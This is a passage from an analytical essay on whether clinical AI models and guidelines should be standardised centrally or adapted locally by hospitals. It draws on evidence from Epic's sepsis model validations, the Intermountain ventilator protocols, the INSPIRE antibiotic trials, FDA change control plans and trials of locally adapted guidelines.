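Even a small local test measures how a model performs on the hospital's own patients, although the small number of patients at each hospital is one argument for central standards. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases and the model catches 40. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. A study of thousands of cases elsewhere would give a narrower interval, but the model's sensitivity at this hospital may be different.

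Fifty cases are also enough to reveal a serious failure. If the vendor promised a sensitivity of 80% and the model caught only 15 of the 50, the confidence interval would run from about 19% to 44%, and the hospital could confidently reject that figure. The Toronto team discovered in a trial of 150 children that its model's performance had collapsed. False alarms are even easier to measure, because most patients do not have the condition. At the Tufts sepsis rate, a sample with 50 cases would include about 1,465 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate specificity to within two percentage points.

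A small hospital would struggle to notice a gradual decline in sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, comparing 50 cases from before the fall with 50 from after it would detect the change only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need roughly 300 cases from each period. The 25-bed hospital, with 33 cases a year, would need about nine years to collect each set.

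For conditions too rare to test locally, Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their results, or that hospitals rely on regional or national validation and state the uncertainty. Hospitals could also limit the tool to common presentations on which it has a good record. Pooling brings back some of the central organisation that local validation was supposed to replace. Bielick and colleagues are firmer about hospitals that lack the means to evaluate AI safely, and question whether these hospitals should deploy it at all.

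### The same argument about guidelines

Supporters of local adaptation reason similarly about clinical guidelines. A recommendation can rest on excellent trials and still fail in a hospital that cannot carry it out. Guidance to give antimicrobials promptly is hard to follow at night if the pharmacy is closed and the ward keeps no first doses. Staff who receive an unworkable protocol will find ways around it, and they may also ignore the parts they could have followed.

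Supporters also expect staff to follow a protocol more closely if they helped to write it, because they know the reasons for each step and had a chance to remove what would not work. Something similar may apply to AI. Interviewees for Health Education England's *Local validation* suggested that health workers may hesitate to adopt a tool if they cannot judge whether it suits their setting and patients.

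A local committee might remove a step because it is inconvenient, and staff might then follow the weaker protocol faithfully. Better adherence therefore does not prove that adaptation helps patients, so trials of adapted guidelines need to measure patients' outcomes as well as adherence.

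## The case for fixed limits with local choice inside them

The third view tries to stop local committees from dropping useful steps and national bodies from insisting on steps that make no sense on a particular ward. A central body fixes the parts of a tool or protocol that should be the same everywhere, sets limits on some others and leaves the rest to the hospital. New York's sepsis regulations work roughly this way, requiring every hospital to have a protocol but letting each write its own. Most of the argument is about which parts belong in each group.

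### Sharing out the oversight

Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to regulators in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*. They argue that central regulation alone will not keep clinical AI safe, effective and fair once there are many tools that each need adapting to different hospitals and to changes over time. For example, if all 95 organisations with Epic's newer sepsis model refitted it to their own patients, the FDA could face 95 versions of one product.

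Panch and colleagues would reserve central regulation for software that acts without a clinician's review, software with a high potential to harm patients, and algorithms designed for national use. Local bodies would oversee the rest. Epic's sepsis model shows how hard it can be to separate the two groups. A clinician reviews each alert, which suggests local oversight, but 731 hospitals use the model and a missed case of sepsis can kill, which suggests central regulation.

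Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also objects that the FDA can do little about how each hospital uses a tool. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, Price (2022) points out that AI might help most in poorly resourced clinics, while developers usually build it in well-resourced hospitals. Price therefore wants some oversight to happen locally, with policies to ease the cost.

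Price's later paper, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, adds that errors often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice one has no obvious way to tell others. Under purely local oversight, the next hospital would have to discover the same fault for itself. That is a good reason to set a common method of reporting errors, even if hospitals decide almost everything else.

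### Core and adaptable components

Implementation science, which studies how to bring proven practices into routine use, makes this division between core components, which a practice needs in order to work, and adaptable components, which a site can change without losing the benefit. In a vaccination programme, the dose is core and the clinic's opening hours are adaptable.

The table applies the same thinking to hospital alerts and adds a middle category for settings that a hospital may change within limits.

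| Element | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute drug contraindication (a condition in which a patient should never receive the drug) | Fixed | The danger comes from the drug and the condition, so it does not depend on the hospital |
| The definition of the illness that a model predicts | Fixed | Outsiders cannot compare hospitals that count different things |
| Reporting of serious errors | Fixed | Rare harms become visible only when someone pools the reports |
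| The alert threshold | Adjustable within bounds | The best score depends on patients and staffing, but a very high one would in effect switch the tool off |
| How long repeat alerts stay muted | Adjustable within bounds | Some wards check patients more often than others, but sepsis can worsen within hours |
| The first-choice antibiotic | Adjustable within bounds | Resistance and pharmacy stock vary, but the drug must still work against the likely bacteria |
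| Who receives the alert | Local | Only the hospital knows who is on duty and free to act |
| Where the alert appears on the screen | Local | Staff know which screens they read, and a poor choice is easy to reverse |

A central body can require every hospital to display a drug warning and still let clinicians override it.

Some of these placements could be wrong. For example, patients got antimicrobials sooner in the trial that also sent sepsis alerts to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist made the difference, then who receives the alert is a core component, even though it looks like a local matter. Researchers would have to vary one component at a time to find out, but most trials test the whole package.

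### The ventilator protocols at LDS Hospital and Intermountain

The oldest working example comes from LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, part of the Intermountain Healthcare system, and concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). In ARDS, injured lungs fill with fluid and the patient usually needs a ventilator. Staff must choose the size of each breath, the share of oxygen in it and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Breaths that are too large damage the lungs further.

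LDS Hospital has used computerised protocols for these decisions since 1987. *Computerized protocols and bedside decision support*, by one of their developers, recounts that the team first used them in an experiment, and after two years clinicians asked to use them on other patients too. *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) describes the protocols for blood oxygen, which by then had run around the clock for 80 patients.

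The computer applies its rules to the patient's latest measurements and issues a specific instruction. A patient whose oxygen improves at a higher pressure will get different settings from one whose oxygen does not, even though the same rules apply to both. This is the developer's reply to clinicians who fear "cookbook" care. It is also a reply to some arguments for local adaptation, because a shared rule can account for differences between patients without changing from one hospital to the next.

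Hospitals that had not helped write the protocols then used them. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial of 200 patients with ARDS at ten US centres. The computer issued 38,546 instructions, and staff followed 94% of them. They did not follow about 23 instructions for each of the roughly 100 patients on the protocol.

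Patients on the protocol had less organ dysfunction and less lung injury from overstretching. Survival and time in intensive care did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large drop in deaths. If 40% of the comparison group had died, mortality on the protocol would have had to fall to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

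This result supports central standards as much as it supports the third view, since one hospital's rules worked in ten other places. But the rules relied on direct measurements of the patient, such as blood oxygen, so they were less vulnerable than many prediction models to differences in how hospitals order tests or code drugs.

Between April 2016 and July 2017, Intermountain added shared ventilator protocols to the record system used by its 17 intensive care units. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes the oxygen protocol, which aims for a fixed range of blood oxygen but offers a choice between a normal and a high pressure strategy. A physician has to order the protocols for each patient. A respiratory therapist must then accept or reject every instruction and give a reason for each rejection, according to *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence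 to lung-protective ventilation* (Knighton, Kean and colleagues, 2020).

The third view depends on the protocol's owners reviewing those reasons. If therapists in several hospitals reject the same instruction on the same grounds, the owners can use those cases to improve the rule for everyone. If nobody reads the reasons, a bad rule stays in place, and each therapist has to work around it separately.

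Staff must also use the protocol in the first place, and at Intermountain they often did not. Knighton and colleagues found that staff used at least one of the protocols for only 28% of 2,911 ventilated patients up to October 2017, with sites ranging from 0% to 91%. The 94% in the trial is the share of instructions that staff followed once a protocol was running, so the two figures are compatible. Some Intermountain units had also had the software for only a few months.

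The first breath setting was within the recommended size for 42% of patients, and this share tended to be higher at sites that used the software more. Yet the researchers interviewed 47 staff at three sites and heard that small breaths were standard practice and that physicians consistently ordered the protocols. Staff also described losing autonomy to the computer and having no clear measure of success from the organisation.

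The smaller hospitals used the protocols for 47% of their patients, compared with 27% at the large referral centres. Only 145 patients were in the smaller hospitals, so the gap may not be typical. Still, small hospitals were evidently able to use protocols that they could never have written themselves.

### The INSPIRE antibiotic trials

Four more recent trials, known together as INSPIRE, tested a similar arrangement on a much larger scale at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. Doctors often start patients on extended-spectrum antibiotics, which also act against resistant bacteria, because they do not yet know which bacteria they are treating. Most of these patients would do as well on a standard drug, and the broader drugs encourage resistance.

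*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of the trials to bear on the question of local data. When a clinician outside intensive care ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for pneumonia in the first three days of a patient's hospital stay, software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria that the drug targets. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic. The clinician could switch to it with one click or override the prompt.

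The estimates made limited use of local data. The researchers built their models from the records of 199,903 patients at 140 HCA hospitals. The models used more than 50 variables, most of them about the patient, but one was the rate at which each hospital's own cultures grew resistant bacteria, so two identical patients could get different estimates in different hospitals. Every hospital had the same models and the same 10% threshold. The threshold followed a precedent in the guidelines of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, and national experts vetted it, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *INSPIRE Abdominal & Skin/Soft Tissue Infection Trials* (2024). The models put more than 96% of pneumonia patients below the threshold, so the local rate probably changed the advice for very few of them.

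The trial randomised 59 hospitals. Thirty continued their routine antibiotic programmes, and 29 added the prompts along with extra teaching and feedback on prescribing. Extended-spectrum treatment in the first three days fell from 614 to 429 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days in the prompt group, and from 633 to 615 in the routine group. After adjustment for clustering by hospital, the prompt group had a relative reduction of 28.4%. Length of stay and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups.

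Most clinicians who saw the prompt overrode it. They switched to a standard drug for only 591 of 4,718 patients (12.5%). The override rate alone would have made the software look like a failure, because much of the benefit came earlier, when clinicians in the prompt group chose an extended-spectrum drug first for 26% of patients, compared with 36% in the other group.

Gohil and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the teaching and feedback, though the rapid fall in prescribing makes them suspect that the prompt mattered a good deal. The teaching included each hospital's own resistance figures. A hospital that copied the software but skipped the teaching might therefore unknowingly leave out a core component.

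The other trials covered urinary, skin and abdominal infections, and UCI Health puts the reductions across all four trials at between 17% and 35%. The largest reduction came from 92 hospitals in Gohil, Septimus and colleagues' *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection*. That trial's result on transfers to intensive care was indeterminate, and the data were compatible with a transfer rate up to 23% higher in the prompt group. Doctors are especially reluctant to use narrower drugs for patients with cancer. A further analysis of these patients, Gohil, Avery and colleagues' *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026), found reductions of 17% to 27% under the same threshold.

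The fixed parts left hospitals some room to adapt. During the pneumonia trial, hospitals in the two groups reported 39 changes they wanted to make to their own antibiotic programmes, and only two conflicted with the trial's protocol. But these hospitals belonged to one company, which held all their records in one data warehouse, and few national bodies have access to so much data. The trials are good evidence that fixed limits with some local data can beat routine practice. They don't show whether this approach beats full local tuning, because no group of hospitals set its own thresholds.

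### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Under US law, central approval of a model can also cover later changes to it. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A law passed in December 2022 allows the manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

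Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a plan describes each intended change and how the manufacturer will make it. The plan covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the result a new version must achieve before release. The manufacturer must also assess the risks and benefits of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

The guidance allows a plan to cover changes that are identical on every copy of the device or changes that differ between sites to suit local conditions. The maker of a sepsis model could ask for permission to refit it to each hospital's records, with a new version going live only if it performs at least as well as the old one on that hospital's recent patients. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn a sepsis alert into a test for kidney failure.

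The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that wants its own version has to wait for the manufacturer to include local changes. The plan does not authorize the hospital to retrain the model itself. Software legally exempt from the device rules needs no plan, so its vendor can decide how much local change to allow. The EU's rule on substantial modifications gives manufacturers a similar reason to plan ahead.

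### Who sets the limits, and whether they bind

Everyone who might decide what is fixed has an interest in the decision. A vendor can save on support by declaring most settings fixed, while a hospital committee can call any inconvenient step adaptable. Independent experts may be more neutral, but a bad choice by them affects every hospital. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold above 10% might have been safe and reduced antibiotic use further, but no hospital in the trial could test a higher one.

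The line Panch and colleagues draw around clinician review is also open to doubt. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a growing body of research that finds physicians and other staff poorly prepared to act as the final check on AI. If that is right, a doctor's presence is a weak reason to exempt a tool from central regulation, and regulators should first ask for evidence that doctors catch its mistakes.

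Limits can also be too wide to matter. Four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues needed sepsis thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases. A rule that allowed that whole range would permit nearly every choice a committee was likely to make. A narrower range of 20 to 30 would restrict those choices, but the system that needed 14 would miss more cases than it wanted to, and the one that needed 37 would have extra false alarms.

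It may be better to set the required result centrally and let each hospital choose how to reach it. A central body could require each hospital to catch at least 60% of its sepsis cases, cap its false alarms, and let it use any threshold that meets both limits. All four health systems could then meet the 60% requirement with different thresholds. The 25-bed hospital has too few sepsis cases a year to show that it met the requirement, so it would need to pool several years of cases, or join similar hospitals and accept a threshold chosen for the group.

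## Whether locally adapted guidelines improve care

Hospitals were adapting clinical guidelines long before they had AI models to adjust, but there is surprisingly little evidence from guidelines that local changes help patients. In *Locally adapted guidelines*, Pieper, Pachanov and colleagues (2025) searched two large medical databases for randomised trials of guidelines that a region, hospital or other local body had adapted. They found five, published from 2000 onwards but run more than 20 years ago.

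All five trials were cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers assigned whole practices or hospitals to a group, not individual patients. This suits guidelines because a doctor who has read one cannot set it aside when treating a patient in the control group. Only one trial randomised hospitals treating their own patients. The other four took place in general practice or primary care clinics.

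The trial reports contain little about the adaptation. Pieper and colleagues found that only a Dutch trial made its changes explicit and only a Bristol trial gave a reason for adapting the guideline, which was to create shared ownership between GPs and specialists. No trial reported using local data to justify its changes. This is a problem for supporters of adaptation, whose main argument is that local patients and resources differ.

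The table shows what each group in the five trials received.

| Trial | Randomised | Adapted-guideline group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, heavy periods or urinary incontinence | 4 hospitals | Adapted guideline for one condition | No adapted guideline for that condition |
| Bristol, mental disorders | 30 practices | Adapted guideline, with meetings to introduce it | Usual care |
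| South-western United States, smoking | 18 veterans' facilities | Adapted guideline within a large improvement programme | A guideline, with audit and feedback |
| Melbourne, childhood asthma | 29 practices | Adapted guideline, with or without workshops | Teaching on an unrelated subject |
| Apeldoorn, Netherlands, type 2 diabetes | 30 practices | Adapted guideline, with help from nurses | Usual care |

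None of the studies gave one group the original guideline and another the adapted version while providing both with the same teaching and support. A good result could therefore come from the local changes, the teaching or just having a guideline.

The Scottish trial is the closest to a hospital committee's situation. Each hospital received an adapted guideline for one of two conditions and served as a comparison for the other. But for each condition, the trial compared only two hospitals with two others. Even if the guideline had no effect, both hospitals that received it would do better than both of the others one time in six by chance. Including 888 patients does not solve this problem, because patients in the same hospital share its staff and habits.

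In Bristol, 15 practices each sent a GP to workshops with local psychiatric staff to revise a World Health Organization guideline on mental disorders. They added thresholds for specialist referral and a list of local services. Every GP in these practices received a copy, and each practice held a meeting about it. Afterwards, the GPs identified 48% of the patients whose questionnaires suggested a disorder, compared with 55% in practices that had continued as usual. After adjustment for the practices' earlier performance, the identification rate was 6.6 percentage points lower in the guideline practices, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points lower to 6 points higher. Patients' symptoms three months later did not differ significantly either. Nobody measured whether the GPs used the guideline, so it is unclear whether they found it unhelpful or did not use it.

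The American trial tested a broader programme, in which veterans' facilities set their own priorities and drew up plans to improve how they helped patients stop smoking. Yano, Rubenstein and colleagues (2008) put the result in their title, *Targeting primary care referrals to smoking cessation clinics does not improve quit rates*.

The Melbourne trial had a more encouraging result. In *An interactive workshop plus locally adapted guidelines* (Liaw, Sulaiman and colleagues, 2008), GPs and researchers adapted Australian asthma guidelines to a poor area with many recent migrant communities, in about 12 hours of discussion. One group of GPs received the adapted guidelines at workshops, another received them without workshops, and a third had teaching on ear, nose and throat problems.

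GPs who attended the workshops became better at judging the severity of an asthma attack than the other two groups. The groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main outcome, which was whether GPs gave children a written plan for managing their asthma. After six months, 15 of 17 GPs in the workshop group reported using such plans, compared with 13 of 15 who had only the guideline and 6 of 9 who had neither. All of these figures come from the GPs' own answers. The workshop group's advantage over GPs who had the same adapted guideline is evidence for the workshops, but it doesn't show whether adapting the guideline was worthwhile.

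### The Dutch diabetes trial

In the Apeldoorn trial, the local guideline for type 2 diabetes was stricter than the national one of 1999. Both aimed for an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) below 7%, but the national guideline accepted values up to 8.5% and the local one only up to 8.0%. The local limit for blood pressure was 140/85 instead of 150/85. The local guideline also changed the indications for two classes of blood-pressure drug and added rules on when specialists should send patients back to their GP.

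Pieper and colleagues report that an insurance company initiated the adaptation, and they found no stated rationale for it. They list the adapted guideline as the trial's only intervention, but the trial's own report, *Implementation of locally adapted guidelines on type 2 diabetes* (van Bruggen, Gorter and colleagues, 2008), also describes support from specialist nurses. The nurses helped practices in the local-guideline group identify barriers to change, trained staff, encouraged check-ups every three months and gave feedback on performance. The other practices continued as before.

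After a year, 88% of patients in the local-guideline group were having check-ups every three months, compared with 69% in the other group. Staff measured blood pressure every three months for 83% of patients in the local-guideline group and 66% in the other, and weight for 79% and 49%. But blood sugar, blood pressure, body mass index and patients' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, though there was a marginal difference in cholesterol.

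A second paper, *Clinical inertia in general practice* (van Bruggen, Gorter and colleagues, 2009), used pharmacy records for 1,283 of the patients to test the researchers' suspicion that doctors were measuring more but not treating more. In both groups, about 90% of patients with cholesterol above the target had no increase in treatment within six months. For blood pressure, the figure was 63% in the local-guideline group and 73% in the other.

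Because the limit was stricter in the local-guideline group, more of its patients also started with blood pressure above their limit (76%, compared with 61% in the other group). Combining these figures suggests that about 28% of all patients in the local-guideline group were above the limit and had their treatment increased, compared with 17% in the other group. So the stricter limit, the nurses or both probably changed some prescriptions, though not enough to produce a significant difference in average blood pressure. Doctors were less likely to leave high blood pressure untreated in practices where a nurse took an active part in diabetes care, but the estimate is very imprecise.

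In the trial by Van Bruggen and colleagues, a package of stricter targets and nursing support did not improve patients' cardiovascular risks within a year. Their conclusion that local adaptation does not improve these risks in the short term is broader than the trial supports. The extra check-ups may have had little to do with the adaptation, because the nurses were promoting frequent check-ups.

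### The same guideline, with and without local adaptation

An Australian experiment came much nearer to isolating the effect of adaptation. Silagy, Weller and colleagues (2002), in *The effectiveness of local adaptation of nationally produced clinical practice guidelines*, worked with two Divisions of General Practice (local organisations of GPs) in Adelaide. One Division adapted a national guideline on preventing stroke while the other used the original. They swapped roles for a second guideline, on urinary symptoms in men. Both Divisions introduced both guidelines in the same way.

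GPs became more aware of the guidelines and agreed with more of their recommendations. In the follow-up survey, 38% reported that the stroke guideline had changed their practice, and 52% reported this for the urinary guideline. None of these changes depended on whether their Division had adapted the guideline. Adapting a guideline cost about 5,600 Australian dollars per Division, not counting the cost of introducing it, and did not substantively change its content.

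The Divisions left the recommendations essentially unchanged, so the experiment did not test whether a hospital should change a recommendation that does not suit its patients. It tested ownership, the idea that staff follow a guideline more willingly if local colleagues have worked on it. Most GPs who answered the survey had presumably not sat on the adapting committee, so ownership could still matter to the few who do the adapting.

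The evidence has other weaknesses. Only 184 of the 400 GPs approached completed both surveys, and they reported their own behaviour. Pieper and colleagues class the study as non-randomised even though a random draw decided which Division adapted which guideline, presumably because two Divisions are too few for randomisation to balance the groups. Still, it is the only one of these studies to compare an adapted guideline with the original under the same conditions, and it found no benefit from adaptation.

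### Changing how a guideline is introduced

Silagy and colleagues recommended funding several ways of introducing guidelines at once and spending less on adapting them. Two hospital trials support the first half of that advice. In both, every hospital had the same guideline, and researchers varied the help staff received in using it.

Libby Haskell and colleagues reported the first of these studies in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2021. It covered bronchiolitis, a common chest infection in infants, at 26 hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. Most infants recover with supportive care, and the guideline advised against five things that doctors often try: chest X-rays, antibiotics, steroids, salbutamol and adrenaline. Thirteen hospitals received only the guideline. The other 13 also appointed doctors and nurses to lead the change, sent them to a workshop on training their colleagues, and gave staff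 regular feedback on their hospital's results.

In the hospitals with extra help, 85.1% of infants received none of the five in their first 24 hours of care, compared with 73.0% in the others. The adjusted difference was 14.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 21.7), and the hospitals achieved it without changing the guideline's wording.

Philip Ayieko and colleagues described the second trial in *PLOS Medicine* in 2011. It covered the care of seriously ill children at admission in eight Kenyan district hospitals. All eight hospitals received guidelines, some training and written feedback. Four also had longer training, a local facilitator, visits from supervisors and feedback in person over 18 months.

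By the end of the trial, staff in those four hospitals completed an average of 94% of the recommended steps in assessing a child, against 65% in the other four. They prescribed adequate fluids for 67% of children with severe dehydration, against 41%. Doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic, were too low in 2% of cases, against 9%. These are measures of care, and the trial was too small to establish whether more children survived.

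Local staff did a lot of work in both trials, such as finding out why colleagues still ordered X-rays, but they didn't change the recommendations. Much of what people praise as local adaptation may be this kind of work. Software seems to need it too. Intermountain's hospitals all had the same ventilator protocols, but the share of patients they used them for ranged from 0% to 91%.

The trials leave open whether a guideline's content sometimes needs to change. The advice against giving steroids to infants with bronchiolitis holds in both Auckland and Perth, so there was little reason to rewrite it. But when a guideline requires a drug or test that a hospital does not have, feedback will not make the guideline possible to follow, and its content may need to change.

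### New York's sepsis rule

New York adopted its sepsis regulations in 2013 after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis that a hospital had failed to recognise. Each hospital had to have a sepsis protocol, train its staff to use it and report its results to the state, but it could fit the protocol to its own staffing and equipment.

A protocol for adults had to include blood cultures, a lactate test (which helps show whether the body's tissues are getting enough oxygen) and antibiotics within three hours. For the sickest patients, it also had to cover fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Each hospital decided matters such as who screened patients, what triggered the protocol and who came to the bedside.

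In a 2019 *JAMA* study, Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rule. They used records of about a million sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and September 2015. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so New York's fall was 1.4 percentage points larger.

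Mortality was already falling before 2013, so the researchers also estimated what would have happened if earlier trends had continued. By the tenth quarter after the rule took effect, New York's mortality was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected relative to the other states (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). Critics worry that sepsis mandates lead to overtreatment. Admissions to intensive care did not rise significantly, and *C. difficile* bowel infections, which antibiotics can trigger, became less common. However, doctors inserted more central venous catheters, which carry risks.

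This is the best evidence that such a rule can save lives, but it has weaknesses. Nobody randomised the states, and New York started with the higher death rate, which left more room for improvement. Hospitals that must look for sepsis may also find milder cases, which are less likely to be fatal, so the death rate would fall even if treatment did not improve. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but billing records show this only roughly.

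The comparison also can't show whether central or local control works better, because the other states had no mandate and no state imposed a uniform protocol. New York's improvement may have come from the required steps, the public attention, the duty to report or the freedom to write a protocol that suited the hospital. A trial could separate the effect of that freedom from the others by giving some hospitals a finished protocol and letting others write their own under the same mandate.

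### Formal methods of adaptation

The old trials mostly tested informal adaptation, in which a group of doctors talks until it agrees. Formal methods require the group to follow set steps and record its reasons. One of the best known is ADAPTE, first published in 2005 and updated in 2009, too late for nearly all of the five trials. In outline, it works like this:

1. The organisers choose a topic, check that suitable guidelines exist, recruit a panel and have its members declare their conflicts of interest.
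2. The panel defines its questions, including which patients, treatments, staff, outcomes and settings it has in mind.
3. It searches for existing guidelines and assesses their quality, how up to date they are and whether their recommendations follow from the evidence.
4. It asks whether each recommendation is acceptable and workable in the local setting.
5. It accepts, rejects or modifies each recommendation and records why.
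6. It sends the draft to outside reviewers and to those who will use it, consults the original developers where necessary, and sets a date for an update.

If a hospital cannot give antimicrobials promptly at night because its pharmacy is closed, an informal committee might just extend the time limit for those hours. A panel that followed ADAPTE would have to look at the evidence behind the limit, which concerns the patient's illness, not the pharmacy's hours. It would probably keep the limit and arrange for the ward to stock first doses.

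GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a later method whose name combines adoption, adaptation and development, builds on GRADE, a widely used system for rating how certain evidence is and how strong a recommendation should be. A guideline panel first chooses its questions and matches them to existing guidelines or reviews. It then updates the evidence and adds local information, such as how common the disease is, what treatment costs and what patients value.

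The panel puts all of this into a table with a row for each consideration, including benefits, harms, certainty, cost, fairness and feasibility. It judges each one and compares its judgement with the original panel's, if there is one. The panel adopts the original recommendation if its judgements lead to the same conclusion, adapts it if local facts change the balance between considerations, and writes a new one if nothing suitable exists. Anyone who disagrees with a change can see which row it came from.

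Both methods address faults visible in the trials. A panel in Apeldoorn would have had to explain why it preferred a blood-pressure limit of 140 to one of 150, and to disclose the insurance company's role in the work. The GRADE table also has an obvious place for local data, which none of the five trials reported using.

However, few groups that adapt guidelines follow published methods closely. In *Methods used in adaptation of health-related guidelines*, Abdul-Khalek, Darzi and colleagues (2017) examined adapted guidelines published in journals up to June 2015. Of the 57 that gave any detail about how they were adapted, 34 had not used a published method. The guidelines' quality scores averaged 93% of the maximum for stating their scope and purpose, but only 57% for rigour and 43% for editorial independence, which covers funders' influence and conflicts of interest.

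Most of these guidelines came from professional societies in rich countries. A protocol that a hospital committee writes for its own wards may be better or worse, and outsiders can rarely check because hospitals seldom publish such documents. A language model that draws on a hospital's local guideline can also repeat any errors in it.

*Current knowledge on the adaptation of clinical practice guidelines*, a 2025 review, finds that formal adaptation methods lack standardisation. None of the five trials compared a formal method with informal adaptation, so the case for these methods rests on their logic, not on evidence of better results for patients. Pieper and colleagues want new trials, but only of adaptations with a strong rationale, preferably supported by local data. They warn that adapting a good guideline without such a rationale could undermine it.

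A full formal adaptation also needs people who can search the literature and appraise evidence, and a 25-bed hospital is unlikely to employ them. It could use most of a national guideline unchanged and formally adapt only the one or two recommendations it cannot carry out.

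## Whether one prediction model works equally well in every hospital

A hospital that adopts a national guideline on antibiotics can rely on trials from elsewhere, because the drugs work in much the same way in any city. A prediction model is less certain to work as well elsewhere, because hospitals differ in their patients, testing habits and records. Sepsis prediction is a good test of how much these differences matter, because one model is widely used and researchers have tested it at more than 20 hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call this model, made by Epic, perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

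### Epic's first model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported an AUROC of 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 27,697 of the university's patients across 38,455 hospital stays.

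At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Many of those had already received timely antibiotics. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert could have helped.

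Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and the CDC's, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Epic's first model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

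Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not think its analysis was wrong. Later work suggests that definition and timing account for much of the gap between Epic's results and the study's. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also cite Kamran and colleagues, who found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they kept only the scores from before treatment began. A model with this fault would perform poorly in any hospital, so the Michigan result alone is little evidence of whether performance differs between hospitals.

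A 2023 study is more informative because it applied one method to nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers say this is likely because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. For example, a patient on chemotherapy may have a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count without any infection.

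Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70. A hospital's sepsis rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model there.

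### The pooled results and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction models at 34 sites. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This result adds little new evidence about sepsis because it pools only three studies. Nine of its 11 sites are the hospitals in the 2023 study, and the other two entries both come from the University of Michigan.

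For every model with enough studies to pool, the review found that at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the tests, not chance. A hospital can therefore infer little about its own result from an average of 0.65. In the review, outside tests of Epic's model for general deterioration nearly matched Epic's own, averaging 0.79 against 0.80, but its model for predicting death within a year or so averaged 0.76 in outside tests, against 0.89 in Epic's.

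In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models. A spokesperson said that hospitals can fit the current sepsis model to their own data, and that Epic also advises its customers to validate locally. Epic's point about the age of the evidence is fair, but by its own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

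### The newer model in four health systems

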